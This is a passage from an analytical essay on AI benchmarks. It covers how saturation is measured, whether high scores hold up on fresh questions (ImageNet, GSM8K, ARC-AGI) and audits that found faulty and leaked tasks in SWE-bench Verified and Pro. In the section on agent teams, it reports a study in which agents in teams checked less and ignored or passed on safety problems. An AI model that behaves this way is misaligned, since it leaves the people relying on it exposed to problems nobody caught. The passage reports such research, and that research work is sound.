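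For a given gap between the top two scores, the index is lower near the ceiling than in the middle of the scale, where chance affects scores most. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, top scores of 99% and 97% give an index of 0.36, while 52% and 50% give 0.92. A reader who looked only at the index would think the second benchmark was closer to the end of its useful life, although about half of its questions are still unsolved.

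The index also depends on the date of the leaderboard. For GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the paper lists top scores from 87.7% down to 82.9%, which gives an index of about 0.8. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as clearly saturated, along with many other reasoning tests in science, mathematics and coding. If an out-of-date leaderboard lists five older models with widely spread scores, the benchmark will have a misleadingly low index even if every current model would get nearly everything right.

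### Age and test size

Akhtar and colleagues recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age, number of questions, language and authorship, and checked which were associated with a high index. In a statistical model that combined these properties, age and number of questions had the most consistent effects.

On its own, age has a modest effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 in the youngest group, 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest, but this trend was not statistically significant. The figure for the youngest group is perhaps more useful, because it means that more than four in ten of these widely used tests could barely separate the top models within two years of release.

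Akhtar and colleagues attribute the effect of age to exposure, since developers keep optimising for the same fixed target, but their data offer little direct support for this. If exposure were the cause, popular benchmarks should saturate faster than neglected ones of the same age. After accounting for age, however, they found no significant association between the index and either the number of citations (correlation 0.22, p = 0.12) or the number of developer reports that used a benchmark (0.05, p = 0.73). The study may have missed such an effect because nearly all 60 benchmarks are popular. A simpler possible explanation is that people wrote the older tests to challenge weaker models, so the tests would have become easier as models improved, even if no developer had aimed at them. The researchers say that their analysis does not identify the cause.

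The finding about test size is partly built into the index. With top scores of 92% and 90%, a benchmark with 100 questions has an index of 0.98, while one with 10,000 questions has an index of 0.78. The larger test is rated less saturated even though the models' scores are identical. The formula includes the number of questions, n, because more questions make it possible to detect smaller differences. But since test size is already in the formula, we learn little about benchmarks from finding that it predicts saturation.

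The combined model explains about 88% of the variation in the index among the benchmarks the researchers used to build it. That figure doesn't measure how well the same properties would predict saturation in a new benchmark. One version of the model has 20 coefficients for only 60 benchmarks, and a model that flexible can fit chance patterns in the sample.

### Private questions, open answers and expert authors

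Many benchmark makers keep their questions private so that the answers do not end up in training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that privacy alone does not prevent it. But only four of their 60 benchmarks were private (an earlier version of the paper counted eight). Even if privacy cut the saturation rate from a half to a quarter, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall only from two to one, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. The study shows that private benchmarks can saturate, but it does not rule out that privacy slows saturation considerably.

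Secrecy might also have no effect on saturation, even if it stops models from scoring well by remembering the answers. A private test will still saturate once models are good enough to answer the questions without having memorized them. Refreshing the questions has a similar limit. LiveBench updates its questions to reduce contamination, but new questions of the same difficulty don't give scores more room to rise.

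Open-ended answers made no clear difference either, although multiple-choice tests might be expected to saturate sooner because a model can guess or eliminate options. The study compared 28 closed-answer benchmarks with 31 open-answer ones of similar age, so this comparison is fairer than the one for privacy. Templates, which are fixed sentence patterns that a benchmark's makers fill with different details, showed no significant effect (p = 0.10), though only 14 benchmarks used them.

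The next two comparisons are harder to interpret because the groups differ in age. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answer keys or contamination, were saturated more often than those without, and were about 21 months older. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference between English-only and multilingual tests largely to the multilingual ones being newer. That may be right, but age would need to have a sizeable effect, and the trend in their data is small. The link between faults and saturation could arise because models exploit the faults, because older tests were built less carefully, or because researchers have had more time to find mistakes in older tests.

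Expert authorship is the most promising of the design choices. The 24 benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and the 18 written by crowdworkers had higher rates of saturation. Some expert-made tests, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use. The paper does not report a significance test for the difference in saturation, and the groups differ significantly in age (p = 0.0017), which makes the comparison less secure. Expert authorship also does not guarantee low saturation, since the paper classes both MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond as expert-made. Experts may help mainly because they can write harder questions, in which case the difficulty of the questions matters more than who writes them. Five benchmarks consisted entirely of machine-generated questions and had low saturation, but they were too few and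 too recent to support a conclusion.

### When saturation means success

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined task, and the top models all score near its ceiling, those models can do the task. A developer who wants reliable transcription of recorded speech should be pleased when several systems reach the top of a good transcription test, because the developer can then choose among them by price or speed.

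This interpretation depends on the quality of the test. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented faults. The best models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, but the paper reports contamination, so the scores may partly reflect memory of the problems. In their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because people may conclude that models have mastered something they have not. They are especially worried about government rules that name a fixed list of benchmarks, since officials often cannot update the list as fast as the tests go out of date.

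A test measures only the form of a capability that it contains, even when its saturation index is low. The leading models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam span 11 points, so the test still measures some difference between them, but a buyer who needs an agent to manage a long project cannot tell from these scores whether that difference matters for the work.

A saturated benchmark can still be useful to some people, because the index compares only the five best models on a leaderboard. A test that no longer separates those models may still separate the small models that a company could run on its own computers. It can also reveal that an update has damaged an ability the previous version had.

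### How a stagnant test can become useful again

Suppose all the leading models answer the same 79 questions on a 100-question test and fail the other 21, which require a skill that none of them has. The test cannot separate these models, however much they differ in other ways. If three later models learn the skill to different degrees and also solve 5, 10 and 15 of the remaining questions, they will score 84%, 89% and 94%, and the test will again separate the leading models.

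Akhtar and colleagues expect stagnation on a benchmark to end when the way models work changes, such as when developers introduce models that reason at length or use tools. Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough in model design. In the study by Ott and colleagues, the 241 curves that jumped after a long flat period fit the same pattern. Some of their 378 flattened curves may also have jumped after the data ended.

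A stagnant test will not recover if the remaining 21 questions have wrong answer keys, so someone has to read them before deciding whether to keep the test. Abandoning a benchmark as soon as its scores bunch together can be a mistake, because if the questions are sound, it may be one of the few tests that can measure the next advance.

If new models solve the last questions because they can run code or search the web, the recovered test no longer measures quite what it did. To learn how much the models themselves have improved, an evaluator would have to rerun the older ones with the same tools.

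## Do high scores carry over to fresh questions and new kinds of task?

Researchers can check a high score by testing the model on fresh questions of the same kind, which can show whether it learned to do that kind of task or learned only the particular test. They can also test the same capability with a newer kind of task.

Scores often fall on both fresh questions and new kinds of task, but a fall alone does not mean that the benchmark has stopped tracking the capability. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on the old questions and 80%, 70% and 60% on the new ones. The old scores overstated how often the models succeed, but a buyer who used them to pick the best model still chose correctly. If the new scores are 60%, 80% and 70% instead, the average fall is the same, but the buyer would have picked the worst of the three.

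### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent years comparing vision models on the same ImageNet photographs, and many suspected that the models had become fitted to those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test by following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from Flickr, the main source of the originals, and had crowdworkers check the labels. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original.

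The order of the models hardly changed. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the newest models' lead grew slightly. It should have shrunk a lot if the progress had come from years of tuning to the old photographs.

The drop seems to have come mostly from harder photographs. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of crowdworkers who agreed that each photograph matched its label. On a version of the new test built from the photographs with the highest agreement, models scored about two points higher than on the original test. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found that noise in those agreement figures had made the main new test harder than intended. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful copy of a test can therefore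 be harder than the original, and the resulting drop in scores can look like overfitting.

### New school problems

Contamination made the suspicion more serious for language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8K without help from language models. When other people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

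Some models scored up to eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families lost points at almost every size. The leading models lost very little. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. Unlike the ImageNet drop, this one was uneven, so two models with the same GSM8K score could be several points apart on the new problems, and rankings could change.

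*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. GPT-4o's average score fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%, while some small models lost several points.

A second change, adding a statement that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, lowered scores far more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's score fell to about 63%, the early reasoning model o1-preview's fell to about 77%, and the worst-affected model lost more than 65 points.

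GPT-4o and o1-preview had both scored about 95% on GSM8K, but adding the sentence revealed a difference between them. Memorisation probably doesn't explain most of that drop, because changing only the numbers had barely lowered GPT-4o's score. To solve the altered problems, models had to ignore information, which GSM8K had seldom required.

### Fresh questions for reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering also showed these drops in 2025. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) rewrote 279 difficult competition problems with small changes in wording that made the usual method fail. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the rewritten problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Some models still applied the usual method. The rewritten problems could also be harder, so the drops may reflect both reliance on memorized methods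 and greater difficulty.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by changing the variables and constants in 100 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Such changes should leave a problem about as hard as before, but o1-preview, the strongest of the 19 models tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 points lower on the changed ones. All the other models' scores fell too, ten of them by a statistically significant amount.

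By 2026 the best systems were passing a stricter check. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, so a system that finished training beforehand cannot have memorised them. In July, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's problems, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Practice on similar problems may still have contributed to those scores.

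### ARC-AGI, from puzzles to games

The ARC-AGI series is the clearest record of one named ability tested in several forms. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that existing benchmarks measured the skills themselves. He proposed instead a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three pairs of grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles require no language and little knowledge beyond counting, basic geometry and the idea of an object.

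ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules. Many puzzles require several steps that build on one another, or a rule that changes with context. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a wider useful range of scores as one of the benchmark's goals. The benchmark could count as a successor form or simply as a harder test of the old form, since the first version already had some multi-step puzzles.

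ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is clearly a new kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark series, describes 135 small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

| Version | People | Best AI at or near launch | Best AI in late 2026 |
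|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average on the public evaluation puzzles | About 20%, in the first competition (2020) | 98.5%, shared by ten entries |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average | Low single digits | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 (standard set-up); 100%, GPT-6.2 (provider's set-up) |

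The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by people, but it included only games in which at least two of ten members of the public finished every level. A single person could still fail many of them. For the first version of the benchmark, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and co-workers, 2024) reports that 1,729 people averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. For the second, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that panels solved every puzzle but the average person solved 60%. The best models have therefore scored higher than the average person on both versions, though not on identical sets of puzzles.

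### How far did ARC scores fall, and for how long?

Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The last of these figures is on a different scale. The first two versions count solved puzzles, whereas the third compares a player's actions with a human baseline. The score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI agent took. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count for more.

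An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. So the size of the drop from ARC-AGI-2 is hard to interpret. But the foundation stops an agent once it has used about five times as many actions as humans do, so any agent that finishes every level scores at least about 4%. The models of March 2026 scored below 1%, which means they failed to finish most levels rather than just finishing them inefficiently.

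Scores that low also make it hard to tell which model is better, as scores near a benchmark's ceiling can. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on launch day with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third with 0.25%, but the foundation's paper, revised in April, ranks Opus 4.6 first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 4.7, then scored 0.18%.

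Vahdati and colleagues reviewed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three between the first version and the second, whatever the method. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. Their figures for frontier models fit that conclusion less well, because those scores fell by only about a quarter, from 93.0% to 68.8%. Later results count against it more strongly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, with entries held to a tight computing limit.

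The fall in scores on ARC-AGI-3 was even shorter-lived. In September 2026, less than six months after launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own memory features. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

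### Did the models keep their order?

ARC Prize's results table has 19 entries with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the ten entries that did best on ARC-AGI-2, it is about 0.77. The table includes both small, cheap models and the largest ones, which raises the correlation across all 19 entries, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not all appear to come from the same set-up. With those reservations, ARC-AGI-2 was a good guide to which models were broadly strong.

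Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 were a much poorer guide to ARC-AGI-3 performance when choosing between models with similar scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and GPT-5.6 Sol was two points ahead on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were level on ARC-AGI-1 and about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but scored 2.6% and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3.

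Some of these gaps reflect the software around the model, often called a harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action in the official set-up. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, and reported a score of 38.3%, which would put it ahead of Opus 5. But a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% would be nearly fivefold, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games.

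Later models provide a better comparison. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scores 100% with its provider's set-up and 70.3% with the standard one, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, evidently with its provider's set-up. Which model ranks first therefore depends on whether the memory features count as part of the model. This question hardly arises with static puzzles, because the model receives everything at once, but an agent has to carry what it has learned from one move to the next.

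Chollet does not accept harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as evaluators report them and their cost. This seems right for a buyer, who would use those settings too. The standard set-up is more useful to a researcher who wants to compare models under equal conditions.

### Did the models learn the ability or the genre?

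The foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions. As evidence, it points to a record of Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The model received grids of bare numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet its reasoning used ARC's own colour code, in which 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. A program can check answers to such puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning behind the correct solutions, millions of times. Chollet had warned in 2019 against tests on which developers can raise scores with unlimited practice data.

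Private questions do not rule out practice of this kind, because a model can learn the type of task without seeing the test. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones as well as harder. This mattered because, in early experiments, harnesses improved scores on some new games but not others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6's score rose from zero to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at zero on a different game.

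The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, nearly quadrupled the previous record on that benchmark. ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning. But on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

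We would expect this pattern if training on similar games explained part of the gain, though a single private benchmark can't show what Anthropic trained on. Better reasoning and practice may both have contributed. The same uncertainty applies to the near-perfect scores since September. Testing on new games by other designers would help resolve it. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

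### Mathematics, from school problems to open ones

The mathematics problems used to test AI have gone through a similar series of forms, but the measurement has been less orderly. Unlike a GSM8K problem, an olympiad problem requires a proof, which may take a gifted student more than an hour to find. With an open problem, nobody knows at the start whether the statement is true or which methods could settle it. The solver may have to abandon weeks of work, and experts or a proof-checking program must verify the result.

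The best models reached about 95% on GSM8K in 2024. That summer, Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. That November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. GSM8K scores were already too close to the maximum to reflect this progress. Scores on harder tests also neared the maximum, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

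So the ability did extend to later forms, but we can't check whether the models kept the same ranking. Companies choose which open problems to attempt and have little reason to announce failures. A proof shows conclusively that a system solved a problem once, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with another system's. Ability at this level also didn't carry over to every task that looks easier. GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Members of the public who finished one of the benchmark's games typically needed about eight minutes.

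On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as a benchmark. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that AI companies' race to solve them is harming the field. When people worked on a famous problem for decades, they usually developed new concepts along the way, so a solution was a fairly reliable sign that understanding had grown. If a machine can produce the proof without anyone learning those concepts, a solution is no longer a reliable sign of understanding, which is close to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

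A valid proof of an open problem is a real achievement, not a stand-in for one, so it shows what the systems can do. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and those theorems now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone finds the proof illuminating. But the medallists' complaint is about what people learn, and a valid proof doesn't answer it. 안, in *[오그랲] 수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다…2026년은 특이점의 원년일까?* describes mathematicians who need AI's help to understand the enormous proofs that AI has produced. If that help works, people's understanding may catch up with the results, but a count of solved problems would not measure it.

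### From single agents to teams

Teams of agents are a newer form, and two studies from November 2026 compared them with single agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave agents software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but results improved when the researchers named one agent safety lead or had a coordinator publish a safety specification.

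*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a limited resource. The users as a group did worse when each had a separate agent than when one agent served them all. Agents with separate users have a reason to compete for the resource, so this result could arise even if every agent were excellent at its own job.

Both studies therefore measure conduct and group outcomes more than ability. They are good evidence that safe behaviour by a single agent does not guarantee safe behaviour by a team, but they don't show whether a model that writes better software alone also does so in a team. To find out, researchers would have to give several models the same large projects, once as single agents and once as teams with the same total budget, and compare the two rankings.

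## What happened to coding tests as models moved from functions to projects?

Researchers have written a new kind of coding test each time AI models took on a new kind of programming work. Auditors have since reviewed many of the tasks individually, so we know more than usual about why scores stalled and how much the later gains reflected better programming ability.

### From one function to a whole codebase

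*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a brief description, such as adding up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the function, a program runs it on about eight test cases, and the model gets credit only if the function passes them all. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their model, Codex, had learned from public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published exercises.

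Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one try at each. To estimate the chance of at least one success in k tries, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 answers to each problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A problem with 20 correct answers out of 200 has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 66%. With 100 tries per problem, Codex's score rose to 70.2%.

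The higher figures assume somebody can tell which answer is right. A version of Codex with further training produced at least one correct answer in 100 tries for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers took only the answer the model gave the highest average probability, the score fell to 44.5%. Codex could often write a correct function without being able to pick it out. That weakness matters much more for an agent that has to decide for itself whether its work is finished than it does when test cases sort the answers.

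*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved from single functions to real software, with 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. The model receives an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, and the project's code from before it was resolved. On average, the code runs to 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and the programmers' own solution changed about 33 lines. The model has to find the right place to make the change and leave everything else working. A program scores the result by running tests that failed before the original fix and passed afterwards, along with a median of 51 tests of code that already worked. The model must pass them all without seeing them.

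Claude 2, the best model at launch, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had to answer in a single reply and couldn't search the code, so a simple search program chose which files to show it. At one setting tested, that program missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the fix. Finding the right code was part of the difficulty, but clearly not most of it.

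### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Many of the SWE-bench tasks were faulty. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to each task, and kept 500 as a cleaner set called SWE-bench Verified. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports that the engineers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for tests that might reject valid solutions.

Developers soon reported Verified scores with nearly every major model. Then progress slowed, and the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find the cause. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the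 138 problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem is to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

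In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task description left out. For example, one change to the mathematics library sympy dealt with three separate issues in one function. The benchmark task describes only one of them, but its tests check all three, and models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of problems had other faults.

OpenAI also suspected that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter named `edit_only` that isn't explicitly specified in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

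To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 could see the solution and had 15 turns to vary its prompts and draw out details that the other model could know only from training. A judging model rated each reply, and for the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini recited a fix down to the line numbers. The probe proves that leaks exist, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorised, so it isn't clear how many points the leaks added to the models' scores.

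### A ceiling near 84% and scores of 95%

The faults imply a rough limit on what a model could score without leaked knowledge. If 59.4% of 138 problems are faulty, that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was already close to that, which could explain why progress had slowed.

Scores then rose well past the limit. R&D World (2026) collected the following figures, in percent, from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models up to June 2026.

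| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9 | 77.8 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 58.6 | 83.4 |

Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on Verified, so it failed about 22 of the 500 problems. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 faulty problems, it must have passed the other 60 or so.

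A model that remembers the name `get_annotation` from leaked material will pass a test that a better programmer without the memory would fail. When memory gets a model past an obstacle like this, its higher score is little evidence of programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores for this reason and asked other developers to stop as well.

But a model could score above 84%, because OpenAI counted extremely difficult problems as faulty, as well as impossible ones. A model that has learned pylint's naming conventions might guess `get_annotation`. One that tests its fix to the sympy function thoroughly might find and fix the other two faults without being asked. Stronger models should manage this more often, even without leaks. The true limit could also be lower than 84%, because the audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. If o3 solved some of those partly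 from memory, a model without that memory might fail them.

Other reviewers found fewer faults. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems in Verified were flawed, which would put the highest achievable score between 90% and 95%. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests. These solutions covered 27 issues, and the maintainers would have accepted one for only a single issue. With so few issues, the true share could be as high as 19%. Maintainers also turn down working code for poor style, so their refusal doesn't prove that a solution was incorrect.

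We therefore can't say how much of the rise from 81% to 95% came from memory, how much from good guesses and how much from better programming. A lead of one or two points on Verified is only five or ten problems, and many of the problems that still separate the best models may be faulty.

### SWE-bench Pro, recommended in February and dropped in July

When OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI test with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probe had found fewer leaks in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and reviewers began to find the same kinds of faults as in Verified. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required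 the exact class names the original programmers used.

In May the company Datacurve checked how accurately Pro's tests grade solutions. It drew 30 Pro tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each solution worked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the solutions judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

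At those rates, a model that solved every task would score 76%. The errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A model that truly solves 70% of the tasks would score about 56%, and one that solves 50% would score about 42%, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 14 points.

Datacurve's own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, had error rates of only 1.1% and 0.3% according to the same judge. The difference could plausibly come from how the tests were made. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written checks of what the software does, whereas Pro took its tests from the history of real projects. Still, the judge was a language model that could make mistakes, and Datacurve had an interest in the outcome.

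OpenAI had no such interest, having recommended Pro itself, and it came to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, finding 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, and this process found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. After less than five months with Pro as its preferred replacement, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026 (date from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*).

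OpenAI did not name a successor this time, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed Pro from its coding agent index in mid-June.

A broken task doesn't always lower a score. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Another 24.7% had faults that might block a correct solution. If those faults always did, no model could score much above 75%. The best models scored 80%, so they must have passed some of these tasks. Good guesses about unstated requirements probably explain part of this, since OpenAI had found few leaks in Pro, at least in the models it probed in February. That is some reason to think guesses also helped on Verified.

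### Working in a terminal

A SWE-bench task ends with a change to some files. Terminal-Bench instead gives an agent a command line on an isolated computer and a job such as setting up software. The agent has to read what each command returns and decide what to do next, and an early mistake can damage the system it is working on. When the agent stops, a program tests the final state of the computer.

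By June 2026, Terminal-Bench separated the leading models less clearly than SWE-bench Pro did. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by more than ten points on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 led by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gap too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 may be better at terminal work than at repairing repositories. It also ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own software for coding agents, which may have helped.

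Safeguards can also affect these comparisons. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 sometimes scores lower than Mythos 5 because it passes certain requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. This may account for some of the 3.7-point gap between them on Terminal-Bench. On FrontierCode, a harder coding test, Fable 5 scored only 29.3% but was well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as it was on Pro.

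### Building a compiler from scratch

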